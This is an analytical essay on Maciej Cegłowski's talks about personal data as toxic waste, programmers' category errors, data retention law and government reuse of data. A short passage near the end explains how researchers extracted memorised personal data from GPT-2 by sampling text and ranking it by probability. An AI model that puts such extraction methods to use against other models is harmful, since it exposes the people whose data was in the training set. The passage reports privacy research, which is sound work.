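# Maciej Cegłowski's "Haunted by Data" and "The Moral Economy of Tech"

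## What the two talks say, and to whom

"Haunted by Data" (2015) and "The Moral Economy of Tech" (2016) are short talks by the Polish-American programmer Maciej Cegłowski about the records that technology companies keep on people. In the first, he told an audience of data professionals that personal data resembles nuclear waste because it stays dangerous for longer than any company can guard it. In the second, he told social scientists that programmers mistake the world for software, and that this mistake has produced a system of surveillance that nobody takes responsibility for. Both talks are polemical and full of jokes, but each makes an argument specific enough to check.

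Cegłowski comes from Warsaw and moved to the United States as a child. He worked as an engineer at Yahoo and other companies, and in 2009 he founded Pinboard, a website for saving links and copies of web pages. He was its "sole employee", according to his conference biography in beyond tellerrand's *The Internet With a Human Face* (2014). Pinboard carries no advertising and charges its users instead. In his *Opening Statement to the Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee* (2019), he joked that Silicon Valley considers charging $11 a year for a useful service "an extremely exotic business model". On Pinboard's blog (2016), he reported 24,000 active users, revenue of $234,000, running costs of about $17,000 a year and no outside investment.

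He therefore makes his living from stored data, and he does not object to all storage. Pinboard mostly holds what its users chose to put there. His target is behavioral data, meaning records of what people do around computers (their searches, clicks and locations) rather than what they deliberately say or submit. He also has a commercial interest, since Pinboard competes partly on privacy, and he has said that stronger privacy law would help his business.

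### "Haunted by Data"

Cegłowski gave the first talk on October 1, 2015, at Strata+Hadoop World in New York. Hadoop is free software that spreads the storage and processing of data over many machines, and the conference served the trade that had grown up around it under the name "big data". In plain words, big data is the practice of gathering records in enormous quantities, often before anyone has a question to ask of them, and searching them for patterns later. The sponsors sold the tools for doing this. The chief information officer of the CIA had spoken the same morning. The text that Cegłowski published on his own site, as Idle Words' *Haunted By Data* (2015), comes down to the following steps:

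1. Records about people can hurt them for as long as they live, while the companies that hold the records fail or change hands much sooner.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which records will become dangerous, because the people in power change.
3. Governments take companies' data when they want it badly enough, and commercial collection gives them cover to collect on the same scale.
4. Large stores of data also mislead their owners, who start to trust quantity in place of knowledge of the subject.
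5. Sooner or later some widely publicized failure will turn the public against the industry, and crushing regulation will follow.
6. Companies should therefore collect less, store less and delete sooner, and a law should limit behavioral data to 90 days.

Cegłowski supported the claim about changing power with examples. People in 1940s Hollywood mixed with Communists while the Soviet Union was an American ally, and ten years later the same acquaintances could end a career. He also imagined a gay blogger in Moscow who opens a private LiveJournal diary in 2004. A Russian company buys LiveJournal in 2007, and a few years later the state adopts homophobia as an ideology. The blogger did nothing careless. Cegłowski then asked his listeners to imagine Richard Nixon logged in to their data center with full access, and to consider whether that frightened them.

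Cegłowski's separate argument that data misleads its owners concerns machine learning, in which programmers fit a system to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. He saw "a little bit of a con" here, because each side relies on the other for an understanding that neither has. The people who sell data storage promise that clever algorithms will make sense of whatever a company collects, and the people who write the algorithms are assured that with enough data they don't need to understand how the process works. The process produces a trained model, a large set of numbers that its owner can keep using after deleting the examples. Cegłowski spelled out that last property only in 2019, and it matters for his remedy because deleting old records does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them.

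Cegłowski gave two examples of the limits of data, and the first is stronger because it shows people changing their behavior in response to measurement. Electronic devices in trucks log a driver's speed to enforce limits on working hours, but only once a minute. A tired driver ten miles from a motel can therefore speed up to 45 miles an hour between readings, slow to under ten for each one, and repeat this all the way there. Logging once a second would prevent this, but drivers would then look for another way around the device. The second example is drug research, where the number of new drugs per billion dollars has halved about every nine years since 1950, although each step has become more efficient. Cegłowski took this as a sign that a data-driven approach suits biology badly. But the decline began decades before anyone spoke of big data, so it can show at most that better data failed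 to reverse it.

Cegłowski argues in the talk that stored data is full of secrets and gives its holder power over people, but also that analysts learn little from it. These claims are compatible, despite first appearances, because looking a person up is different from predicting what people will do. A hostile official who wants to ruin someone needs that person's file, not a statistical model, so the file is just as dangerous when the forecasts are bad.

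### Earlier uses of the waste comparison

The writer Cory Doctorow compared personal data to nuclear waste before Cegłowski did, in a *Guardian* column of January 2008, after the British tax authority lost the records of 25 million people. In the column's opening lines, reposted in the Goldstein Report's *Personal data is as hot as nuclear waste*, Doctorow noted that wags had already named the loss the "Privacy Chernobyl". In the extracts on his site, Craphound, under *guardian column treat personal data like the nuclear material it is* (2008), he proposed that anyone who gathers information on others should pay in advance for its long-term handling, since the public otherwise bears the damage when a database leaks. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the column in *Data as Pollution* (2008) and pointed out that he had called data the pollution problem of the information age two years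 before.

Cegłowski first used the image in a talk in Düsseldorf in May 2014. MetaFilter's *The Internet With a Human Face* (2014) quotes his description of large collections of personal data as easy to generate, easy to store for a while, highly toxic and nearly impossible to dispose of. The New York talk does not mention Doctorow, and we can't tell from the likeness alone whether Cegłowski took the idea from him or reached it separately. Doctorow was friendly about it when he recommended "Haunted by Data", remarking only that he had been using the metaphor since 2008.

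### "The Moral Economy of Tech"

Cegłowski gave the second talk in Berkeley in June 2016, at a meeting of the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE), an association of scholars who study economic life. The meeting had about 1,000 participants. Its program, in SASE's *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), lists a one-hour panel on June 26, with ten minutes for each speaker. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies Silicon Valley, moderated. Cegłowski spoke alongside the sociologist Kieran Healy and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher known for his warnings about losing control of advanced AI.

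In *SASE Panel on The Moral Economy of Technology*, Healy opened the discussion by explaining the title. "Moral economy" originally meant an informal but forceful control that a community exerts over a market, putting fairness above efficiency. The historian E. P. Thompson had in mind eighteenth-century English crowds who were angry about the price of bread, and James Scott had in mind the duties that peasant farmers in Southeast Asia owed one another. Healy thought this sense fitted information technology poorly and proposed a wider one. Technology companies moralize about their products, which count and classify people's actions in order to improve them, and they preach social progress through disruption. He traced this attitude to Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte, French thinkers who hoped to replace politics with administration by scientific experts. Healy's sense reverses the direction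 of control, since companies now try to improve the public.

Cegłowski did not define the phrase. His own contribution, which he published as Idle Words' *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), ends nearer to Thompson than to Healy, with a demand that the public restrain the sellers. He got there as follows:

1. Programmers learn their trade on systems that other people designed, and they carry the confidence this gives them into a world that works differently.
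2. Their software gives them power over millions of people, but they do not accept that they should answer for it, and machine learning offers them a way to disclaim responsibility.
3. In trying to automate everything they have built the largest surveillance apparatus in history, and it now pays for the industry.
4. Ordinary people cannot realistically refuse to take part.
5. Democracies sometimes adopt terrible policies, and a government that did so would find the apparatus ready for use.
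6. The public should therefore bring software under democratic control and forbid permanent stores of personal information.

The economic part of this argument concerns "surveillance capitalism", the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for business built on tracking people and profiting from the records. Cegłowski used the term without naming her. He described this business as a ratchet, because none of the pressures on companies leads them to collect less. Nobody knows quite what the data is worth, but every company gains by having more of it than its rivals. People grow resistant to each new form of tracking, so companies must keep finding others, and investors reward whatever looks novel. Defenders of tracking reply that users agree to it in exchange for useful services. Cegłowski answered that early factory owners had defended sixteen-hour days on similar grounds, saying that workers had freely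 signed the contract. He had a fresh example of how little choice people could have. The day before he spoke, the US customs service had announced that it wanted to ask visitors for their social media profiles, and a scholar without any would have had to explain why at the border.

He drew his scenarios from the politics of that summer: mass deportation from the United States, drone strikes guided by phone records, a Britain no longer bound by European law, and a Polish government that would investigate miscarriages as possible crimes. He feared a dictator less than a policy with majority support against a minority that most voters despised.

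Both talks treat stored data as a danger in itself and the industry's confidence in its data and code as misplaced. "The Moral Economy of Tech" adds responsibility and politics. In New York, Cegłowski had appealed to self-interest, telling companies that people share more with a service that forgets and that an angry public would otherwise regulate them "into the ground". In Berkeley, he blamed the people who write the software and left the remedy to everyone else. He also counted worries about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, among the "fake problems" that distract programmers from real ones, a pointed remark with Russell on the panel.

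Democratic control is an odd remedy if the threat is a democratic majority. Cegłowski seems to have seen this, since he called making the surveillance apparatus politically accountable a great goal but said the aim should be to dismantle it, so that a bad government would find little to use. The "workable compromise" he then offered is weaker. It would limit only what anyone may store or sell and would allow all kinds of surveillance, including the live monitoring in his own deportation scenario, where the authorities listen to phone calls for Arabic or Spanish.

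### First reception and the Senate hearing

The trade press took "Haunted by Data" in good humor. BigDATAwire's *Big Data Really Freaks This Guy Out*, published the day of the talk, called his vision apocalyptic but "tough to ignore". It repeated his advice to collect less, store less and not keep data forever, but left out the 90-day law. A year later the data scientist Vicki Boykis (2016) also remembered the keynote as encouraging companies to regard data as a liability. His advice on voluntary measures therefore seems to have reached more of the industry than his call for legislation, although two writers are thin evidence for that.

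Outside the industry, the warmest readers already agreed with Cegłowski. On DSHR's Blog, the engineer David Rosenthal connected the talk to his own complaint that health companies were collecting patients' data without informed consent. The first real objections came from readers commenting on Boing Boing's *Big Data's religious faith denies the reality of failed promises, privacy Chernobyls*. One pointed out that automated DNA sequencing had advanced biology enormously, and another that many large data sets have nothing to do with people. Both objections challenge the claim that big data disappoints, but not the claim that personal records are dangerous to keep.

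The Berkeley talk drew a similar response. Healy called it excellent and borrowed its description of machine learning as "money laundering for bias", but he used the phrase for what society gets if the new technology does not really work. He thought that academic critics of technology tend to assume that the systems perform as advertised. He worried instead about companies selling broken products to schools, police forces and hospitals, where people have to live with the results. Doctorow praised the talk in Boing Boing's *Moral economy and software development* and stressed that state surveillance relies on data that companies collect, so governments have little reason to curb that collection.

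Cegłowski presented both arguments to the US Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs on May 7, 2019. The committee's hearing notice, *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2019), lists two other witnesses, one from the German Marshall Fund and one from the accounting firm PwC. IAPP's *senate committee imagines future financial privacy rules*, a report from the privacy profession's association, describes his testimony as the most impassioned of the day. The written version, Idle Words' *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2019), is much more sober than the talks. He compared the internet economy to the earliest days of the nuclear industry, repeated the laundering phrase, and warned that a lender could use machine learning to evade the laws against discrimination in credit. He still wanted a legal limit on how long companies may keep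 behavioral data, but he no longer specified a number of days.

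## Personal data as toxic waste

Cegłowski compares stored personal data to radioactive waste to make four claims. The harm outlasts the institutions guarding the data, bulky low-grade data is dangerous too, nobody can tell in advance which data will do damage, and one accident could turn the public against the whole industry. The first three claims hold up well, partly for reasons unrelated to radioactivity. The fourth relies on an inaccurate history of nuclear power.

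### Where the comparison holds

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and personal data for about a lifetime, or longer if it also affects someone's children. Both need a keeper that lasts as long as the danger does. In the text of "Haunted by Data" on Idle Words, Cegłowski wrote that no one knew what would become of Twitter in five or ten years. Seven years later, Elon Musk bought the company and its records. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 and sold its customers' DNA data along with the rest of the business.

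At a Senate hearing in 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Cegłowski about the breach at Equifax, a credit agency that had exposed the details of 147 million Americans. She wanted to know whether anything could restore the victims to their earlier position. "No. That ship has sailed," he answered, according to the printed record. Senator Sherrod Brown asked whether any organization had protected sensitive data well over a long period. Cegłowski said the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, came closest, but by 2025 it was giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers.

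Nuclear plants also produce low-grade waste, such as used coveralls and contaminated soil. Cegłowski likened it to the ordinary records that companies guard less carefully than medical or financial files. A fitness tracker can reveal a lunchtime affair, and a search engine that stores what people type also stores the passwords they paste in by mistake. Brown gave a real example of a fitness app that revealed the locations of secure military sites by publishing a map of its users' combined running routes. *Two In Two Days* (DSHR's Blog, 2015) quotes Doctorow, who thought that even "dilute" data becomes deadly when enough of it leaks.

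Data is worse than radioactive coveralls in one respect, because two harmless sets of records can identify a person once somebody joins them, while a second pile of coveralls only doubles the radioactivity. Cegłowski's written testimony, Idle Words' *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy (Senate hearing)* (2019), gives a standard example. Many people share your date of birth, gender or zip code, but usually nobody else in the United States shares all three.

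Cegłowski's comparison of data to radioactive waste fits least well with the claim that nobody knows what will become dangerous. Engineers can calculate how hazardous a barrel of waste will be in 500 years, and it will nearly always be less hazardous than it is today. But a diary entry can be harmless for ten years and then become evidence. Cegłowski's imaginary gay blogger in Moscow would have fared worse after the talk than before it, because LiveJournal moved its servers to Russia in 2016 and Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist in 2023. Eric Schmidt of Google had suggested that people avoid doing anything they would not want made public, but the blogger would have had to predict the law to follow that advice.

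The "What would Nixon do?" test helps companies act on this uncertainty, because picturing the worst recent person in power is easier than guessing which records will turn out to matter. The test also draws on real events. Nixon's men broke into a psychiatrist's office to find an opponent's records, and his administration's abuse of tax files led Congress to restrict what the IRS may share.

The artist and writer James Bridle took up the comparison within weeks in *Big Data, No Thanks* (2015), a lecture given in Toronto. Bridle credits both Doctorow and Cegłowski, and describes being forced by "Haunted by Data" "to up my game somewhat". Bridle went further and compared big data to the bomb itself, pointing out that early computers did the calculations for nuclear weapons. This is good history of computing, but it is a weaker argument about storage than the waste comparison, because a bomb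 does its damage when somebody chooses to use it, while stored waste can leak by accident.

### Three Mile Island and the missing reactors

Cegłowski told his New York audience that nobody had broken ground on a new American nuclear plant since 1973, because people "got spooked" by the sight of men in protective suits on an island in Pennsylvania. He meant Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979.

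His date of 1973 is wrong. Regulators issued a construction permit for the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina in 1978, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves construction of first nuclear units in 30 years* (2012). They approved two more reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012. Builders finished the concrete foundation of the first of these on March 14, 2013, more than two years before the talk, as Power Magazine reported in *Construction Begins at Two U.S. Nuclear Reactors*. Blake, writing for the American Nuclear Society, counted that month's work in Georgia and South Carolina as the first start on a power reactor since 1978. Even if new units at an existing plant like Vogtle don't count, 1973 is still wrong because Shearon Harris was a new plant. Cegłowski may have been thinking of Watts Bar in Tennessee,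 where, according to the EIA, work began in 1973 on a reactor that came online only in 2016.

He gave the Senate a different date, 1977, for when the last American reactor was built. Construction started around then on the last reactors before the long gap. Vogtle's first two reactors opened in 1987 and 1989.

Construction starts dried up before the accident, so fear of the accident cannot have started the decline. Utilities had been canceling orders since the mid-1970s, as building costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly. The accident made recovery harder, but cost remained a problem long afterwards. EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) puts the price of the two new Vogtle reactors at more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and the first opened seven years late.

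Public fear has not proved permanent either. The United States is trying to revive three closed nuclear plants, largely to supply data centers, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). One of them is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, the plant Cegłowski had used as a warning to the data industry. It is expected to return to operation in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

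The data industry has had large accidents of its own without suffering the fate Cegłowski predicted. Warren told the 2019 hearing that Equifax had lost no major clients after its breach and that its revenue had risen by more than $200 million in 2017 and another $50 million in 2018. Scandals have had some effect on the law. Peter Chase of the German Marshall Fund testified that Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying added to the political pressure for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. But Europe was already drafting that law, and the companies it regulates have kept growing.

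### What people can do with data but not with waste

Data differs from nuclear waste in ways that both support and weaken Cegłowski's comparison. Anyone can copy data almost effortlessly, so a company that guards its own copy perfectly still can't control one that a thief or a customer already holds. But the holder of a record can destroy it, while a plant operator can't destroy plutonium. Cegłowski's early description of data as nearly impossible to dispose of is accurate for leaked copies but exaggerated for the originals. He conceded in 2019 that deletion takes work, because engineers design most systems, especially backups, never to lose anything. Still, a company that keeps old records has chosen to keep them, which makes it more responsible than the nuclear comparison implies.

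Data also has uses that waste lacks. Banks need transaction records to catch fraud, doctors need medical histories, and auditors may need sensitive data to find out whether a system discriminates. Cegłowski's own business depends on storing data, and he argued only that tracking is worth less than its sellers say. His evidence was the *New York Times*, whose advertising revenue in Europe rose after the GDPR took effect and the paper replaced advertising networks there with direct sales. A small site without the newspaper's fame and sales staff might well have lost money.

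### Collect less, store less, delete sooner

In the 2015 talk, Cegłowski ranks his remedies. His first choice is for companies to collect no data, just as a person without money need not worry about muggers. If they must collect it, they should avoid storing it, and instead use samples or process the data as it passes through. If they must store it, they should not keep it forever, sell it to a data broker or forget it in a cheap archive. He then proposes a law that would limit the storage of behavioral data to 90 days.

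Google's policies gave Cegłowski's argument some support. In 2019 he cited its decision to let users have their location data deleted automatically after three or 18 months as evidence that a company that makes its money from tracking does not need to keep everything. In December 2023 Google went further and announced that it would move location histories onto users' phones and delete them after three months by default. That is very close to 90 days, although Google chose the period voluntarily and can change it.

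In his Berkeley talk, Cegłowski changed the nuclear comparison from waste to reactors that produce plutonium, which he said the world forbids whatever their owners promise. By that reasoning, society should dismantle the surveillance apparatus. The compromise that followed in Idle Words amounts to letting the reactor run and regulating its output, since it limits only storage and sale.

Suppose a service has tracked its users at a constant rate for ten years. Under the compromise's 90-day limit, a thief who copied everything would get about 2.5% of the records that would otherwise have been there (90 days out of 3,650). The true share is probably higher, because tracking tends to grow. If the volume of records doubled every two years, the latest 90 days would hold about 8.5% of the total, so the limit would still spare users more than nine-tenths of the exposure.

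But the calculation assumes a thief who takes the data only once. An intruder who stays for a year, or an official with continuous access for that long, gets the 90 days of data already stored plus everything recorded during the year. A retention limit therefore does very little against a government that is already watching people, though it does protect them from a future government that wants to look into their past.

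The proposed 90-day law has another gap because it covers only behavioral data. The Moscow blogger, the most memorable victim Cegłowski describes, wrote his diary on purpose, so the law would not have deleted it.

### The deportation scenario

In Cegłowski's 2016 scenario of mass deportation, phone calls would be monitored for Arabic or Spanish, the FBI would demand Facebook's information on every user born abroad, and police would use phone records to find people in hiding.

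When the US government tried to expand deportation in 2025, it began with files it already held. In July 2025, under an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the IRS started processing ICE's requests for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, describes how little the IRS checked these requests. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer, but the IRS procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, whether or not it was a real zip code. The IRS shared 47,289 records before a judge stopped it. An appeals court upheld the block in September 2026 under the restrictions that Congress had passed after Nixon.

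Officials at Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, improperly gave ICE data about millions of people, and ICE passed it on to the data analysis company Palantir, according to court filings reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). A California judge has since limited the use of Medicaid data in immigration enforcement. He ordered 22 states and the federal government to agree on how far the limits reach, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

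Federal agencies have bought commercial tracking data. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) reported that, according to an internal document, the border agency had followed phones with location data from the online advertising industry. It also reported that ICE had bought access to similar tools. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) cites records of an ICE plan to combine a broker's data with a Palantir system. Nobody outside the government knows the full extent of such purchases, so *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) calls for Congress to make agencies disclose them. *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* (Quintin, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the industry's data "an irresistible tool for anti-democratic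 forces", which closely resembles Cegłowski's image of a loaded gun left lying around.

Cegłowski was right that a democratic government would turn existing data against an unpopular minority, and that advertising records would be among the tools. But there is no public evidence that the government made a blanket demand to Facebook for its foreign-born users, or that it listened en masse for foreign languages. The tax and health files matter most for his proposal, because a 90-day limit on behavioral data would not have covered information people gave the state in order to pay tax or see a doctor. A court stopped the IRS by enforcing a restriction on sharing, after the agency had already shared tens of thousands of addresses.

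### The pregnancy scenario

In Cegłowski's Polish scenario, government agents would search social media, fitness trackers and card receipts for signs of pregnancy and report their findings to the police. Poland's parliament rejected the abortion bill on which the scenario was based in October 2016, after mass protests. A 2020 court ruling nevertheless imposed a near-total ban on abortion.

The closest parallels come from the United States, where the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. That year police in Nebraska, who were already investigating a teenager and her mother, used a warrant to obtain their private Facebook messages about abortion pills. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched a national network of more than 83,000 license plate cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records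 the Electronic Frontier Foundation later obtained show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors about charging her, and the prosecutors told them they could not.

In both cases somebody alerted the police before the police searched the data. American investigations of self-managed abortion usually start this way, with a report from a health worker or an acquaintance. No program is known to have searched a whole population's data for signs of pregnancy, as Cegłowski imagined one might. A 90-day limit would have made no difference in either case. The Nebraska messages were about seven weeks old. The Texas deputies needed only recent records from a wide enough license plate network, and the company that runs the network normally deletes its images after 30 days.

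### Trained models and deleted chats

Machine learning gives companies another reason to keep data, one that barely figured in the 2015 talk. Cegłowski told the Senate that machine learning's "voracious appetite" for data and computing power pushes companies to collect as much as they can and favors the largest companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar argument. Its co-founder Meredith Whittaker, now president of the messaging service Signal, does too, and describes AI as an outgrowth of the surveillance business.

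The link is weaker for language models than for advertising systems, since much of the models' training text comes from public web pages. It is growing stronger as companies begin to train on conversations with users. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would keep chats for up to five years, instead of the usual 30 days, if users allowed training on them.

Cegłowski also testified that training works as "a kind of one-way function". He said nobody could run a trained model backwards to reconstruct its data, or make it forget a particular part. He was right that no general procedure turns a model back into its training set, but researchers can extract some of the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that language models can memorize rare sequences such as credit card numbers. In 2021 Carlini's group recovered hundreds of passages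 word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names and phone numbers.

The method works because a language model learns to predict the next word, and when it has seen a passage often enough, its best prediction is the rest of that passage. The researchers generated a large amount of text, picked out the parts to which the model assigned unusually high probability, and checked them against the training data. Later work found that larger models memorize more, that repeated passages are the most likely to be reproduced, and that commercial chatbots also sometimes reproduce training text, in some cases long stretches of books. Most training data does not come out this way, and developers have made extraction harder. But a company can't assume that deleting the original file removes a person's details from the model. Retraining without the unwanted records works but is expensive,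 and quicker methods often leave traces that researchers can recover.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge each model separately and may order the deletion of one that its developer trained unlawfully. In several settlements since 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission has also made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. A retention limit that applied only to the original records would not cover models trained on them, and might encourage companies to train models before the 90 days ran out.

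A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI, which the *New York Times* and others were suing for copyright infringement, to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days, and millions of people with no part in the lawsuit lost that protection. The duty to preserve new chats ended in September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing. This is good evidence for the order of Cegłowski's remedies, in which not storing data comes before deleting it, because a court can suspend deletion only if the company has stored something.

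### The law on keeping data

The EU's GDPR already requires data minimization. Companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires, with no fixed number of days. Chase told the Senate that minimization does not in itself cap the amount of data, because large-scale analysis can be the stated purpose. He added that many people saw the ban on reusing data for incompatible purposes as potentially a bigger obstacle. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

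The United States regulates personal data mainly by sector and by state. Congress considered general privacy bills with data minimization rules in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither. California forbids companies to keep personal information longer than their disclosed purpose reasonably requires, and Maryland limits collection to what a requested product or service needs. The other half of Cegłowski's compromise concerns the sale of data. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted to stop government agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take up the bill. The nearest American equivalent to his fixed deadline is a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to destroy fingerprints, face scans and similar data within three years of a person's last contact with them.

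## Treating the world as a software problem

Cegłowski thinks companies trust their data too much partly because of how programmers learn their trade. They start with systems that other people designed. These can be enormous, but they follow rules, behave the same way every time, and make sense to anyone who finds the right way to look at them. People who are good at understanding them come to believe they can work out any system from first principles. They then apply this belief to society, which nobody designed, which changes in response to attempts to change it, and which they can't study from outside because they live in it. In "The Moral Economy of Tech", Cegłowski calls this a "category error", which means treating something as a kind of thing it isn't.

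This description fits the programmers of 2016 better than today's AI developers. Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained model, so its makers have to study it by experiment, much as biologists study a cell. They have less excuse for thinking they can understand any system by analyzing it, since they can't understand their own product that way.

### Three habits and the Oakland test

Cegłowski blames the category error for three bad habits. First, programmers look for solutions that work everywhere and forever, because solving the general case saves them the trouble of solving each particular one. Investors who want huge returns encourage this, and small improvements that require working with outsiders as equals bring little prestige. Second, programmers put their own comfort first and excuse it as preparation. An old adage recommends spending half the time allotted for cutting down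 a tree on sharpening the axe, and Cegłowski thinks the technology industry has been sharpening for forty years. He says it has turned San Francisco into a "residential theme park for tech workers", surrounded by poverty. Third, programmers want control without responsibility, which machine learning offers them.

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar complaint to the first and third of these. They object to the goal of autonomous systems that outperform people in one field after another, because pursuing it tends to leave decisions to "an engineering elite". They would rather build tools that help people cooperate.

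Cegłowski's remedy is to judge technologists by what they have done for their neighbors. He says they should make Oakland, a city with a great deal of poverty across the bay from San Francisco, habitable before we believe their promises to make Mars habitable. They should also fix BART, the local commuter railway, or at least ride it, before they revolutionize transportation. He expects them to protest that the Bay Area's problems are hard because they involve politics, but he thinks these problems should involve politics, since politics is how people avoid murdering each other.

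The Oakland test works well for promises to improve society, because the evidence comes from a place where the people making the promises have money and influence. It works badly as a general rule, since a vaccine can save millions of lives without lowering the rent in the city where scientists developed it. Engineers don't govern Oakland either, so its troubles are weak evidence about what they can build. Driverless taxis are an awkward case for Cegłowski, because companies tested them on San Francisco's streets and they work there, while BART still has its problems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider such cars safer than human drivers and cite public resistance to them as an example of how a fixed attachment to the status quo can block progress.

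### When people react to measurement

"Haunted by Data" (2015) applies the same criticism to data analysis, where data collectors and programmers each rely on the other to make up for their own ignorance of the subject. Cegłowski jokes that the law should require a framed photograph of Robert McNamara on every Hadoop cluster. He describes McNamara as a smart and decent man who watched the dashboard and never looked out of the window. As US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, McNamara tracked its progress through statistics such as the number of enemy dead.

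The example is stronger than Cegłowski's brief account suggests, because officers whose careers depended on the body count had reason to inflate it. But analysts in McNamara's own department studied the combat records and found that the enemy started most of the fighting. It could therefore control its own losses, so a strategy of killing soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them was unlikely to succeed. The analysts' work was sound, while the body count was misleading, because the analysts had used the data to answer a sensible question.

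Cegłowski's other illustration is an old Soviet joke about a nail factory. Planners judge the factory by how many nails it makes, so it makes hundreds of millions of tiny, useless ones. The next year they judge it by weight, and it makes a single giant nail. The truckers who speed up between readings of their electronic loggers are gaming a measurement in the same way. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

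However, people can game a measurement only if they know about it and have something to gain. Truckers meet both conditions. Someone whose phone quietly reports their location to an advertising company usually meets neither, so the record is likely to be accurate. Cegłowski's two complaints about data are therefore in tension, because the surveillance he has most reason to fear, which people rarely notice, also produces the least misleading data.

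### Eroom's law

Cegłowski's main evidence that big data "may actually make things worse" is that drug research produces fewer and fewer new drugs per dollar spent. The drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported this decline in 2012. They called it Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, in contrast to Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

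Cegłowski said that drug research had become eighty times less cost-effective, and the arithmetic is right. If the yield halves every nine years, it falls by a factor of 2^(t/9) after t years. Counting from 1950, that factor reaches 80 after about 57 years, in 2007. By 2010 it is about 100, which matches the hundredfold fall that Scannell reported in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

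Cegłowski considered two ordinary explanations, that chemists had found the easy drugs first and that regulators had become stricter. He dismissed both by asking how they could have made things eighty times worse. But halving every nine years is a decline of only about 7.4% a year, and steady pressures can easily add up to that. The 2012 paper proposed four of them, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarizes:

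- "Better than the Beatles": a new drug has to beat all the old ones, most of which are now cheap generics. It is as if every new song had to compete with Beatles records that cost almost nothing.
- "The cautious regulator": each drug scandal tightens the rules, and they rarely loosen again.
- "Throw money at it": companies respond to problems by adding staff and funds, which raises costs without producing more drugs.
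- "Basic research–brute force bias": researchers overestimate how much molecular biology and the mass testing of compounds improve the odds that a drug will work in people.

Only the last of these is Cegłowski's explanation, and the first two are close to the ones he rejected. Scannell considers the growing stock of generic drugs arguably the most important cause. Generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now, which pushes research toward diseases that no one has yet treated successfully.

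On the last cause, though, Scannell strongly supports Cegłowski. About 90% of drug projects fail in people, though presumably nearly all of them had looked promising in mice or cells. A laboratory test's value depends on how well it ranks drugs by their effectiveness in patients. Lubroth summarized Scannell's finding as follows, and Scannell broadly agreed: raising the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds. A company that collects far more data without improving the test is therefore making the mistake Cegłowski described.

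Cegłowski's comparison of a "chain-smoking chemist injecting random things into mice" with a genomics data center is less fair. According to *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an article in a biotech investor's newsletter, The Century of Biology, the three phases of human trials account for about 68% of direct development costs, and work before the trials for only 7%. Even if discovery were free, drugs would barely be cheaper unless the drugs discovered were also more likely to pass the trials. Genomics seems to help find such drugs. The newsletter reports that drugs whose mechanism is supported by human genetic data are two to three times more likely to succeed.

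Scannell also credits genetics with part of a rise in drug approvals that began around 2010, five years before the New York talk. Approvals had long stood at 20 to 30 a year, then roughly doubled, partly because researchers could match drugs to patients with rare genetic diseases. Each new drug now has fewer potential patients. Scannell called the change in yield a modest upturn in his OECD essay, and in the later interview he described yield as flat. The Century of Biology still treats the decline as continuing. None of these sources describes a recovery, but by Scannell's reckoning the exponential fall that Cegłowski described in the present tense had stopped.

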